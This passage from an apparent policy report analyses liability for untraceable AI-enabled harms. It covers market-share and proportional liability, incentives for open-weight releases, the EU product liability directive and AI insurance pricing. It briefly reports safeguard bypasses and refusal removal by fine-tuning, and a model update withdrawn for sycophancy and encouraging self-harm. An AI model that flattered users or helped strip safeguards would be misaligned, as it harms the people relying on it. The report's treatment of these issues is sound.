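A fixed threshold also discourages growth. If untraceable losses total $1 billion a year, a firm that grows from 1.9 to 2.1 per cent of the market goes from owing nothing to owing $21 million. Phasing in the charge between 2 and 4 per cent would reduce its first bill to about $1 million. The law would also have to count affiliated companies together, or a large developer could split into smaller, exempt companies.

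California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also concentrates on large developers. Both statutes deal with safety plans and incident reports, and neither sets out how to divide damages among firms.

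Thresholds like California's would suit a rule about catastrophes better than one about everyday fraud. A start-up could adapt someone else's model into an effective hacking tool while staying far below both thresholds, and it would owe nothing for untraceable break-ins, however many it caused. The legislature could at least keep such a firm fully liable for any harm that investigators traced to it. The five voice-cloning companies might all be exempt too, unless one belonged to a much larger developer. If all five were exempt, no larger firm would be left to cover the missing share, and without a public fund the father would again receive nothing.

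## How releasers of open-weight models would respond

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the records that could later tie the model to a crime. Ramakrishnan points out that this benefits the developer under the ordinary rules of causation, because victims will often struggle to prove that attackers used a downloaded copy of its model. A developer can therefore reduce its liability by choosing the riskier form of release.

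In an invented example, a developer must decide whether to host a model or publish its weights. A hosted model would contribute to two break-ins a year, each costing $100 million, and investigators could use logs to trace both to the model. A published model would contribute to five a year, because nobody could block suspicious customers, and investigators would trace only one of them to it. Competitors' models cause another six untraceable break-ins a year, so the published model would be involved in four out of ten, and the chance that it was involved in any given one is 40 per cent. The last two columns assume strict liability.

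| Release | Break-ins a year | Traced | Harm | Bill, ordinary proof | Bill, proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 2 | 2 | $200m | $200m | $200m |
| Open weights | 5 | 1 | $500m | $100m | $500m |

Under ordinary proof, publishing the weights saves the developer $100 million a year but adds $300 million of harm. Under proportional liability, publishing costs the developer an extra $300 million, so it will publish only if open release is worth at least $300 million more to it than hosting.

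Ramakrishnan thinks liability for negligence partly offsets the incentive to publish, because a court is more likely to find a developer careless if it chose the riskier release without adequate reason. In the example, the developer would pay no damages for a careful hosted release but $100 million for a careless open one, for the traced break-in. It would then favour hosting, but with only a third of the incentive the extra harm would justify. It may also have commercial reasons to publish, such as drawing customers to its other products. Nobody appears to have measured how much the fear of lawsuits affects the choice.

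### Measuring a releaser's share

The $500 million bill depends on the court knowing how many untraceable break-ins the open model caused. In practice the court would need a substitute measure, and the choice of measure could matter more than any other part of the rule. In the next example, firms A and B sell hosted access, while firm R gives its weights away and also runs a small hosting business. Untraceable break-ins cost $1 billion a year.

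| Measure | A | B | R | R's share | R owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6bn | $3.9bn | $0.1bn | 1% | $10m |
| Customer accounts or monthly downloads | 5m | 2m | 3m | 30% | $300m |
| Estimated share of use | 50% | 30% | 20% | 20% | $200m |
| Share of use × harmful requests completed | 50% × 2% | 30% × 2% | 20% × 8% | 50% | $500m |

If liability shares were based on revenue, R would bear almost none. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the Chinese company Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (pieces of text) that customers sent to its new model and $10 per million that the model produced, and promised to release the weights within two weeks. Moonshot's revenue would reflect use of the hosted model but not of copies that people ran themselves. A revenue-based rule would also restore the incentive that Ramakrishnan describes, since a developer could reduce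 its share by giving its model away.

Downloads are easier to count than private use, but they are a poor measure of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people download OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from one website. One copy may sit unused while another serves thousands of customers, and users can share copies without another download. R could also lower its download count by letting other people distribute the model.

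Companies that run open models for paying customers could supply better figures because they can count the tokens they process. But they can't see how much private copies are used, and those are the obvious choice for an attacker who wants to avoid leaving logs.

A share based on measured risk comes closest to the harm R does, but the usual safety test would understate R's risk because users can remove an open model's refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have already disabled the safeguards of thousands of open-weight text models by training them further on new examples (fine-tuning). Evaluators would have to measure what a model can do after such tampering. Safeguards can also fail without such tampering. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to bypass the safeguards of an open model from the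 Chinese company Z.ai in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers published this through Anthropic, which makes Claude, so a court would want a neutral laboratory to repeat the tests.

The measures also give R very different incentives to make its model safer. If R halved the harm its model does, the total loss would fall from $1 billion to $750 million. R would save $250 million under accurate risk shares but only $2.5 million under revenue shares. R might reduce the harm by removing dangerous material from the training data. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed for training. They also describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks. But another team found that its own version of filtering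 did not work on gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can limit a model's skill at hacking without making it less useful for defence.

### Copies that others have changed

People in different countries often modify an open model several times before anyone uses it to do harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that a single malicious version can reach many users, and that even well-meaning fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A court dividing untraceable losses must decide how much of the harm done by modified versions belongs in the original releaser's share.

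One answer is to charge whoever made or deployed the modified version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open weights, would apply product liability to companies that deploy modified models. Hilbert likewise thinks that the developer should bear less responsibility, and the deployer or user more, when someone downstream removes the developer's safeguards, although he was discussing models that customers reach through the developer's servers. This approach works well for an identifiable company with money, but it would recover nothing from an anonymous hobbyist who uploads a version that never refuses requests.

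A different dividing line would give the releaser better incentives. If R's model would enable three break-ins a year as released, five once users strip out its refusals, and eight after a criminal group trains it on stolen hacking tools, R could reasonably be liable for five, because it can predict that people will remove the refusals and can test the stripped model before release. Charging R for only three would give it no reason to make its safeguards harder to remove. The criminal group should be liable for the other three, which become a missing share if nobody can find the group.

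*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that closed models have the same weakness, since researchers also used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to remove safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a company that runs such a service can inspect what customers upload and close their accounts, while R can do neither.

R might try to shift responsibility through its licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that developers use licences to set the terms of liability as a model passes from one company to the next. It also warns that copyright may not protect model weights, because copyright requires a human author. That would make the licence terms harder to enforce. Even if they were enforceable, a contract between R and a company that modifies its model would not normally bind the victim of a break-in.

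### Public benefits and irreversible risks

The best argument for sparing releasers, as with the free security program, is that they receive so little of the value they create that having to pay for the harm could end a release that does more good than harm. Tse and colleagues list benefits that a hosted service provides less well or not at all. Outside researchers can study a model's internal workings, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own premises, and developers can adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. A company selling access could raise its price to cover the damages, but R can't because its download is free.

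However, a releaser chooses to give up the power to correct its mistakes. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI reverted an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, after outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, but could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in the same way. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 took security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the same skill, but if the attacks do more harm than the defence does good, Z.ai cannot take the model back. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, conclude in their framework that open-weight developers should set more cautious limits before release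 than developers of closed models.

A rule that charges for untraceable harm would make it more expensive to release a model that cannot be withdrawn. If a new model had a 10 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm a year for three years, a developer that hosted it and withdrew it after three months would cause $25 million of expected harm. Publishing the weights at once would raise that to $300 million. A developer that expected to pay for the harm would have good reason to run the model on its own servers first and watch for problems, as Casper and colleagues suggest. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for only 12 days before it published the weights. However, no rule could improve copies already in circulation, so charging companies for models they published before the law changed would take their money without making anyone safer.

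Deciding how much harm a release adds is harder. If R had not published, the attackers in four of its five break-ins might have used a similar open model instead. In that case R's decision added only one break-in, but proportional liability charges it for five. Excusing R for the other four would mean excusing every releaser of a similar model, and nobody would pay for break-ins that their models had certainly enabled. Geistfeld's principle rules out this circular defence as unfair, but does not make the charge economically correct. The first company to publish a dangerous new capability cannot use this defence, because attackers have no substitute. Share-based liability is therefore easiest to justify for releases that make new capabilities public, and hardest for models similar to those anyone can already download.

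### Releasers beyond the court's reach

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If an American court found Moonshot liable for a share of a loss, the victims might still collect little or nothing.

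If R were a foreign company that never paid, either victims would bear its $500 million share under the risk-based measure or A's and B's bills would double. Making A and B pay would compensate the victims but prevent little harm, since neither can withdraw R's weights or repair the copies. Hilbert suggests the nuclear industry's shared pool and the levy that finances vaccine compensation as models for covering such gaps. Both depend on collecting money from companies a legislature can reach.

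The rule could enlarge the missing share. If R were American and stopped publishing models to avoid paying, attackers could switch to a Chinese model. Many would lose nothing by switching, because the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one. The number of break-ins might stay the same, while victims would no longer receive the $500 million that R used to pay. This weakens the case for charging American releasers unless other countries adopt similar rules, or unless an American company is about to release a model that can do something no foreign model can yet do.

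Open models' lag behind closed ones sometimes helps a court. If an attack required a skill that no open model had at the time, the court can rule out every open-weight releaser, and their share is zero. Hacking skill reaches open models more slowly than general ability does. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found a gap of four to seven months for two slightly older open models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. For about half a year after a new hacking skill appears, the possible sources may all be closed models, and a court can reach most of their developers. After that, attackers can switch to open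 copies run without logs, and the missing share is likely to grow.

A legislature could make domestic hosts liable in place of an absent releaser, since a company that runs open models for paying customers has an income and a known address. But hosts can keep logs that help trace attacks, so many of the untraceable attacks would come from private copies. The hosts' lawful customers would then pay higher prices to cover crimes committed with those copies.

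### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) deals with several of these problems. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after that date, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products stay under a 1985 directive, whose definition of a product left it unclear how the directive applied to new technologies. That directive would probably govern the copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released in November.

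The new directive treats AI systems as products and their developers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects without proof of fault. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That exemption may cover few of the leading open-weight models. A company can supply software for free and still be acting commercially, and Moonshot sells access to the same model it gives away. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code, whereas most open-weight developers withhold their training code and data. A university that published a model purely for research would have a better claim to the exemption. If a company then built that model into a commercial product, the company, not the university, would be liable for the model's defects.

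Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes the manufacturer of the new version. But control includes modifications that the original manufacturer "authorises or consents to". Courts will have to decide whether a licence allowing anyone to alter a model counts as consent. A claimant could argue that it does, and that the releaser therefore remains liable for what others do to the model.

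When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. A European firm that sells a product built on a Chinese model might be liable in this way, but if a criminal downloads the weights directly from China, the victim has no importer to sue. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and one that pays can seek contributions from the others under national law. A hacker's part in causing the damage does not reduce what the companies owe the victim.

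These provisions do not make competitors share a loss when nobody knows whose model caused it. The claimant must still prove that a product's defect caused the damage, although a court must presume the link if it is likely but excessively difficult to prove. This presumption helps a victim who knows which model was involved but cannot explain how the model works. A one-in-five chance would hardly count as likely. The claim of the father defrauded by a cloned voice would also fail because the directive does not cover purely financial loss, and companies that suffer break-ins cannot claim because it compensates only individuals.

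The directive forbids member states to adopt stricter or looser rules on the matters it covers, which may prevent a country from adding market-share liability to these claims. It does let them set up schemes, preferably without public money, to compensate victims who recover nothing because no company is liable or the liable companies are insolvent. A government could finance such a scheme by charging AI companies, but it would still have to choose whether to base the charges on revenue, downloads, use or measured risk, and it would still collect little from a foreign releaser with no business in Europe.

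## How insurance premiums would change

A developer that buys liability insurance pays a fixed premium instead of uncertain damages. A share rule would then influence the developer largely through the premium its insurer sets, and any reward for safer behaviour would have to come as a discount on that premium.

### What goes into a premium

*Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for actuaries (the specialists who calculate insurance prices), starts by setting the premium equal to expected claims and expenses plus the insurer's target profit. Expenses include the cost of defending and settling claims as well as commissions and administration.

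An insurer that charged only for expected claims and expenses would break even on average but could fail in a bad year. It therefore needs spare capital, and investors want a return for risking that capital. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Statement of Principles Regarding Property and Casualty Insurance Ratemaking* (1988) accordingly adds one charge for random variation around the expected cost and another for systematic variation, where costs tend to differ from the estimate in one direction.

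Actuaries set these charges in several ways, according to *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992). Some multiply the expected loss by a safety factor. Others add a fraction of the standard deviation, which measures how far results typically fall from their average. Still others raise the premium until the chance of exhausting the insurer's reserves drops below a chosen limit. The actuarial literature gives little guidance on how large the factor or fraction should be.

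### One disaster and ten developers

The following calculation is original to this report. It assumes that ten AI developers each have a tenth of the market and create a tenth of the risk. Together they face a 1 per cent chance each year of one disaster costing $10 billion. One developer's insurer charges a premium equal to its expected loss, plus 10 per cent of the standard deviation of that loss, plus $2 million for expenses.

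| | Culprit always found, pays all | All ten pay by share | Culprit never found, ordinary proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that this insurer pays damages | 0.1% | 1% | 0% |
| Damages it would pay | $10bn | $1bn | $0 |
| Expected loss | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| Standard deviation | $316m | $99m | $0 |
| Charge for variation | $31.6m | $9.9m | $0 |
| Expenses | $2m | $2m | $2m |
| Premium | $43.6m | $21.9m | $2m |

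For a loss L with probability p, the expected loss is pL and the standard deviation is L√(p(1 − p)). Sharing makes a payment ten times as likely but a tenth as large, so the expected loss stays the same while the standard deviation falls by about two-thirds. The premium halves because the insurer can bear smaller, more frequent losses more easily.

The last column is closer to present law, under which insurers pay only expenses for harm that nobody can trace. Compared with that outcome, a share rule raises the premium from $2 million to $21.9 million.

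A share rule for untraceable harm would normally leave the ordinary rule in place for traced harm, so real premiums would lie between these cases. If investigators can identify the culprit in half of all disasters, the insurer's expected loss under ordinary proof is $5 million and its charge for variation is $22.4 million. Adding share-based liability for the other half raises the expected loss to $10 million, but the charge for variation only to $23.4 million. The insurer must already prepare for a traced loss of $10 billion, so an occasional bill for $1 billion adds little to the variation.

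### Insuring the whole industry

The fall in the standard deviation benefits an insurer that covers one developer. It disappears when one insurer covers all ten.

| Developers insured | Expected loss | Standard deviation, culprit pays all | Standard deviation, all pay by share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10m | $316m | $99m |
| 5 | $50m | $705m | $497m |
| 10 | $100m | $995m | $995m |

When the culprit pays everything, a claim against one developer means no claim against the other nine, so the policies offset one another. Under a share rule, every policy pays in the same event. Insurers call losses that hit many customers at once "correlated losses". An insurer of the whole industry faces a 1 per cent chance of paying $10 billion under either rule, and by the same pricing method it would need about $20 million from each developer before expenses.

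The share rule therefore gives the insurer of one developer the same price advantage that an industry-wide insurer already has. Reinsurers, which insure other insurers, may not benefit either, because a reinsurer that backs the insurers of all ten developers still faces the entire $10 billion.

### Discounts for safer developers

Under market-share liability, when a firm prevents a dollar of harm, it and its insurer save only the firm's market share of that dollar. If one of the ten developers halves the risk from its own model, the industry's expected loss falls from $100 million to $95 million a year. The table leaves out expenses and the charge for variation.

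| Rule | Expected payout before | Expected payout after | Discount the insurer can afford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-share | $10m | $9.5m | $0.5m |
| Proportional, accurate shares | $10m | $5m | $5m |

The charge for variation would fall too, bringing the full discount to about $750,000 under market-share liability and $9.8 million under proportional liability. A safeguard costing $3 million a year would pay for itself only under proportional liability. The insurer would also lose money under market-share liability if it spent $1 million a year on inspections to bring about the improvement, because it would save only $500,000 in expected claims.

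An insurer covering all ten developers would collect the whole $5 million saving, or $500,000 per policy, and could pass it on to the developer that had earned it. But competition would make that discount hard to sustain, because the insurer would have to keep charging the other nine developers $10 million each after their expected losses had fallen to $9.5 million. A rival could offer those nine the lower price, and if they switched, the first insurer would lose the premiums that funded the discount.

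Under proportional liability, an insurer could offer the larger discount only if it expected courts to take the safeguard into account when they set the developer's share.

### Paying for rivals' mistakes

Careful firms may not realise that their liability depends on their competitors. In PropertyCasualty360's *Market Share Theory and Defective Products*, an insurance subscriber asks how to explain market-share liability to a pharmaceutical laboratory that believes it has more than enough cover because it tests its products so strictly. Under this doctrine, those tests would not protect the laboratory from paying for harm caused by a competitor's drug.

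An insurer pricing cover for one AI developer would also have to assess the other nine, which it has no right to inspect. If one competitor triples the risk from its model, the chance of a disaster rises from 1 to 1.2 per cent. The expected cost of insuring each of the other developers then rises from $10 million to $12 million under market-share liability, but stays at $10 million under proportional liability.

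One advantage for insurers is that market shares would make premiums easier to calculate. The Casualty Actuarial Society says that the unit used to set premiums should vary with the hazard and be practical and verifiable. It also allows actuaries to combine the experience of similar firms when one firm has too little data of its own. Under market-share liability every developer owes the same amount per unit sold, so an insurer could calculate one rate for the industry and multiply it by each developer's sales. It could even price cover for a newcomer with no claims history, because the rate would not depend on how safe the newcomer is.

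### When the share is uncertain

The court would set each developer's share after the disaster, perhaps years after the insurer had set the premium, and the insurer could not know which measure the court would use. If the insurer in the example thought shares of 5 and 15 per cent equally likely, its expected loss would still be $10 million. The standard deviation would rise from $99 million to $111 million, adding about $1.2 million to the premium.

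Uncertainty about developers' shares matters less to an insurer that covers more of the market. The shares add up to 100 per cent, so if one developer's share is larger than expected, the others' must total less than expected. A mistake about the chance of disaster does not cancel out in this way. If the true chance is 2 per cent instead of 1, the insurer has undercharged every developer by $10 million.

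The law may change after an insurer sells a policy. The drug company Squibb bought the insurance at issue in *E.R. Squibb & Sons, Inc. v. Lloyd's & Companies* (2001) between 1953 and 1976, but California did not adopt market-share liability until 1980. Squibb's insurers could hardly have priced in the new rule. AI insurers face a similar problem. Henson, in *Artificial Intelligence, Judicial Evolution, and Insurance*, argues that courts' growing willingness to hear claims about harmful algorithms will create demand for specialised cover, but considers its scope and pricing uncertain. An insurer that saw a one-in-five chance of a court applying a share rule to an untraceable disaster should add $2 million in expected loss to a policy that would otherwise pay no damages.

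### Which year's policy pays

Delayed injuries can also lead to disputes over which of a company's past insurers must pay. In *Aetna Cas. & Sur. Co. v. Abbott Lab., Inc.* (1986), a federal court in Connecticut heard a dispute between four DES makers and three insurers over cover. The standard policies covered injuries that happened during the policy period. But a woman exposed to the drug before her birth in 1955 might not learn of a tumour until 1975, and the parties disagreed about which year counted as the year of injury.

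Aetna, which had insured all four makers, argued that the policy from the year the injury became apparent should apply. The makers wanted cover under every policy in force between the exposure and the end of the injury, while another insurer proposed the year of birth. The court rejected all three proposals and held that a policy applied if the injury occurred while it was in force, even if nobody noticed at the time.

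The date of injury still depended on medical evidence, and nobody had yet shown when DES injuries occurred. Until a court could rule out a policy, every insurer that had covered the maker between a claimant's exposure and the discovery of her injury had to pay for the maker's defence. This duty applied even to groundless suits, so an insurer might spend heavily on a claim for which it eventually owed no damages.

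Squibb sued its insurers in 1982 over thousands of DES claims. One trial decided when the injuries occurred, and another decided when different layers of insurance had to pay. In 2001, after what the judges counted as 18 years of litigation, an appeal court affirmed most of the lower court's decision but sent back a question about one insurer's duty to cover defence costs from 1971 to 1976.

A share rule would lead to more of these disputes because each claim would involve more companies. If ten developers had each bought a new policy every year for 20 years, one long-delayed injury could involve 200 policies. AI should produce fewer of them than DES did, since a fraudulent phone call or a power cut has an obvious date. But an attacker might use AI-written code to gain secret access to a network in 2027 and do no visible damage until 2029. The insurers could then disagree about when the harm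 began.

Claims-made policies would settle much of that argument. They cover claims that victims bring during the policy year, whereas the policies in the DES cases depended on when the injury occurred. Werner and Modlin, whose main example is doctors' malpractice insurance, explain that claims-made policies shorten the period an actuary has to forecast and so reduce the risk of charging the wrong price. In exchange, the developer takes on some of the risk, because it may have no cover for later claims about old models if its insurer refuses to renew. This is a particular danger for a company whose open-weight models remain in circulation.

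### How underwriters price what they do not know

Economists define ambiguity as uncertainty about how likely an event is. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier journeys, but experts may disagree widely about the chance of an AI disaster. Hogarth and Kunreuther used a postal survey of North American actuaries to test how ambiguity affects prices. The 463 who quoted a price imagined advising a manufacturer on a warranty for a computer part that would cost $100 to repair.

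The researchers told some actuaries that experts agreed on the chance of failure, and told others that experts disagreed and that their best estimate was unreliable. The best estimate was the same in both versions. The researchers also varied whether computers would fail independently or all together. The table shows expected claims as an average percentage of the price.

| | Experts agree | Experts disagree |
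|---|---|---|
| Computers fail independently | 85% | 56% |
| All computers fail together | 60% | 36% |

A lower figure means a higher price. Ambiguity and correlation each made the warranty more expensive, and the combination was the most expensive. Five of the six actuaries who refused to insure anything had received that combination.

The actuaries charged much more when the experts disagreed, even when all the computers would fail together. This conflicts with the standard economic theory of choice, under which only the average of the experts' estimates should matter in that case, because the insurer faces a single all-or-nothing loss. In one version, with 100,000 computers and a 1 per cent chance that all would fail, disagreement raised the median price from about 1.2 times the expected loss to about 11 times. At most 22 actuaries priced each version, so the size of the increase is less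 certain than its direction.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, found the same pattern among underwriters, who decide whether to offer cover and at what price. In one scenario, a leaking underground tank had a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 million loss, so expected claims were $10,000. The underwriters asked for an average of about $17,500 when the probability and the size of the loss were both known. The average rose to $27,000 when experts disagreed about the probability, and to $32,300 when the size of the loss was also uncertain.

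These prices excluded expenses and profit. If AI underwriters added the same margin, cover with an expected loss of $10 million would cost $32.3 million before expenses. The comparison is rough, because only 32 underwriters answered the tank questions and none was selling a real policy.

Some of the margin may be accidental. An actuary may raise a price to allow for ambiguity, and the underwriter may then raise it again without knowing about the first increase. Two successive increases of 25 per cent would raise the price by 56 per cent in total. Kunreuther and colleagues suggest that actuaries disclose their adjustments to prevent this duplication.

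Nobody appears to have tested how a share rule would affect these margins. With fixed shares, an insurer would no longer need to guess which developer's model would cause a disaster, but it would still have to estimate the chance of one. If the shares were open to dispute, it would also have to estimate how much its client would owe. Underwriters might also charge more because all the developers' policies would pay out together, even though the industry's total loss would be no larger.

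### Whether risk-based premiums prevent accidents

Petrol stations provide some of the best evidence that insurance prices can change behaviour. In the late 1980s, American regulators began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to cover the cost. Owners typically paid such funds about $100 a year for each tank, whatever the tank's condition, and fuel taxes supplied most of the money.

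Michigan's fund ran out of money, and from July 1995 tank owners there had to buy insurance from private insurers, who charged according to risk. One insurer's prices in 2004 ranged from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states from 1990 to 2003.

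After the change, leaks in Michigan fell by more than 20 per cent relative to the other two states. The researchers estimate that this prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Stations closed at similar rates in all three states, so closures alone do not explain the difference. Among stations that stayed open throughout, the average number of tanks over 20 years old did not change in Michigan but rose by 31 per cent in Illinois. An owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 a year in premiums by replacing them.

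Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks than its neighbours, which gave it more room to improve. Yin and colleagues also could not completely rule out that privately insured owners hid more leaks. They thought this unlikely, because inspectors or a future buyer would probably find a leak and the penalty for hiding one was $11,000 a day.

The study compares two ways of pricing cover. One of them, the state funds' flat fee, resembles what an insurer would charge under market-share liability. Michigan's insurers could offer discounts for new tanks because each owner was responsible for its own leaks. If every station had owed an equal share of the cost of all the leaks in the state, a private insurer would have saved almost nothing when one owner replaced a tank, and would have had little reason to offer a discount. The evidence therefore favours proportional liability over fixed market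 shares, provided that insurers can tell which AI developers are safer. Tank insurers knew that old steel tanks corrode, but AI insurers have no comparable record linking a model's safeguards to later losses.

Insurance can also make enforcement easier. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, find that it reduced toxic releases from fuel tanks. They argue that fines do little to deter small firms that can declare bankruptcy, and that regulators cannot afford to check every firm's safety practices. Confirming that a firm has insurance is much cheaper. A regulator could check an AI developer's policy just as easily, but under market-share liability it would learn almost nothing about the developer's own safety from the policy's price.

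## Whether insurers would offer the cover

The premiums in the previous section assume that an insurer will sell the policy, but in late 2026 insurers often won't. The largest reported cover for an AI developer is about $300 million, and many insurers are removing AI from the standard policies they sell to other businesses.

### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers often judge new risks by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, applied them to generative AI in 2025 and found that it failed three, strained five and met one. In the paper, two of the failures are the size of the largest possible loss and insurers' ignorance of how clients use AI.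 The paper gives the third as average loss in one place and loss frequency in another.

Four conditions matter most for a share rule. The insurer must be able to estimate its claims, the claims must be mostly independent of each other, the largest loss must have a limit, and the client must not be able to raise the risk without the insurer noticing.

A share rule makes frequent losses easier to estimate. Suppose an industry's models cause ten break-ins a year, and a developer with a tenth of the market causes one of them. If investigators trace every break-in to the developer responsible, this developer's insurer sees about five claims in five years, and its estimate of the yearly rate has a typical error of 45 per cent. Under a market-share rule, it sees 50 smaller claims, and the error falls to 14 per cent. But the insurer learns the industry's average risk from those claims and almost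 nothing about its client's own safety. Nor can it use them to estimate the likelihood or cost of a disaster that has never happened. CSIS notes that false or infringing output has cost companies anything from 812 Canadian dollars, which Air Canada paid over its chatbot's mistake, to the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in a copyright settlement.

Keeping losses independent of one another is harder. Under a share rule, every developer's policy pays out after the same disaster. AI losses are correlated even without such a rule, because thousands of companies rely on the same few models. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a single mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. After one failure, an insurer might face claims from a developer, the hospitals that use its model and, under a share rule, the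 developer's competitors.

An insurer can limit its losses by capping what a policy pays, but any loss above the cap then falls on the developer or the victims. Several liability reduces the cover a developer needs. A developer with a tenth of the market needs only a tenth of the cover it might need under joint and several liability.

The last condition favours market-share liability. Suppose one of the ten developers in the previous section becomes careless after buying insurance and doubles its $10 million of expected harm. Its insurer's expected claims rise by $10 million under proportional liability but by $1 million under market-share liability. The insurer also has less reason to fear that the most dangerous developers will be the most eager to buy cover, since all developers owe the same amount per sale. Market-share liability is easier to insure because the client has little control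 over what it owes, which also gives the client little reason to be careful.

### Exclusions in standard policies

Until recently, standard business policies covered many AI losses because nobody had excluded them. Lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*. This began to change in January 2026, when the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most American insurers build on, introduced an optional exclusion for commercial general liability policies. These basic policies pay when a business injures outsiders or damages their property, and the exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI. By September it was on thousands of policies, according to Rosanes (2026) in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*.

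Regulators have mostly let insurers exclude AI damages. CSIS cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80 per cent of large insurers' requests to do so. More than 60 insurers filed such requests in 2026. Some may not use the exclusions once approved. AIG, for example, has an approved exclusion but says it has no current plans to apply it.

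Under a share rule, the wording of an exclusion could determine whether a firm is covered. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. When the father sues five voice-cloning companies because any of their models could have produced the recording, he alleges that all five used AI. An insurer with this wording could refuse to pay for any of them, including the four whose models did not produce the recording.

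Many of these claims would have fallen outside standard policies anyway. Henson explains that general liability policies cover "bodily injury", which most courts interpret as excluding purely emotional harm. The injury must also result from an "occurrence", meaning an accident, but claimants often allege that a company designed its algorithm to have the harmful effect. Packaged policies for small businesses use the same definitions and are meant for lower-risk firms than an AI start-up. The father's loss is purely financial, so it is neither bodily injury nor damage to tangible property. Before the new exclusion, a general liability policy might have covered losses from an attack on a power grid that injured people or wrecked equipment.

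Henson argues that tort law and insurance develop together. Claimants prefer to sue defendants with insurance and word their claims to fit the policies, while courts consider whether insurance is available before extending liability. But insurers rarely design a product until courts have begun to award damages. This is circular for a share rule, because judges may hesitate to adopt it without insurance, and insurers have no reason to sell cover until judges adopt it. Reinsurers can slow the process further, because an insurer that wants to pass on part of a new risk must persuade them to take it.

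Henson suggests starting with policies that pay only for a company's legal defence. These would be especially useful under a share rule, which brings many companies into every case. The newcomer with 1 per cent of the market might spend $500,000 defending itself against a $1 million share, and with such a policy it could insure a large part of the combined cost. Victims would still depend on the newcomer's own money for compensation.

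### Specialist policies and the developers' own cover

Some insurers do sell AI policies. Armilla AI offers limits of up to $25 million per client and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million, according to CSIS. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than an agreed standard. AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but excludes those that use services such as ChatGPT, whose inner workings neither the client nor the insurer can inspect.

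None of the policies that CSIS describes appears designed for damages based on a share of an industry's harm. A policy with a $50 million annual limit would cover a developer's $20 million share of one $100 million break-in, but not its $200 million share of ten such break-ins in a year. It would pay only a twentieth of a $1 billion share of a disaster.

Frontier developers have found more cover, but it is small compared with what they might owe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon, though Semafor noted that the figure was disputed. Kalinich said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers. CSIS also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have explored captives, which are insurers that a business owns and funds to cover itself. A captive sets aside the business's own money for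 claims and brings in outside money only if it buys reinsurance.

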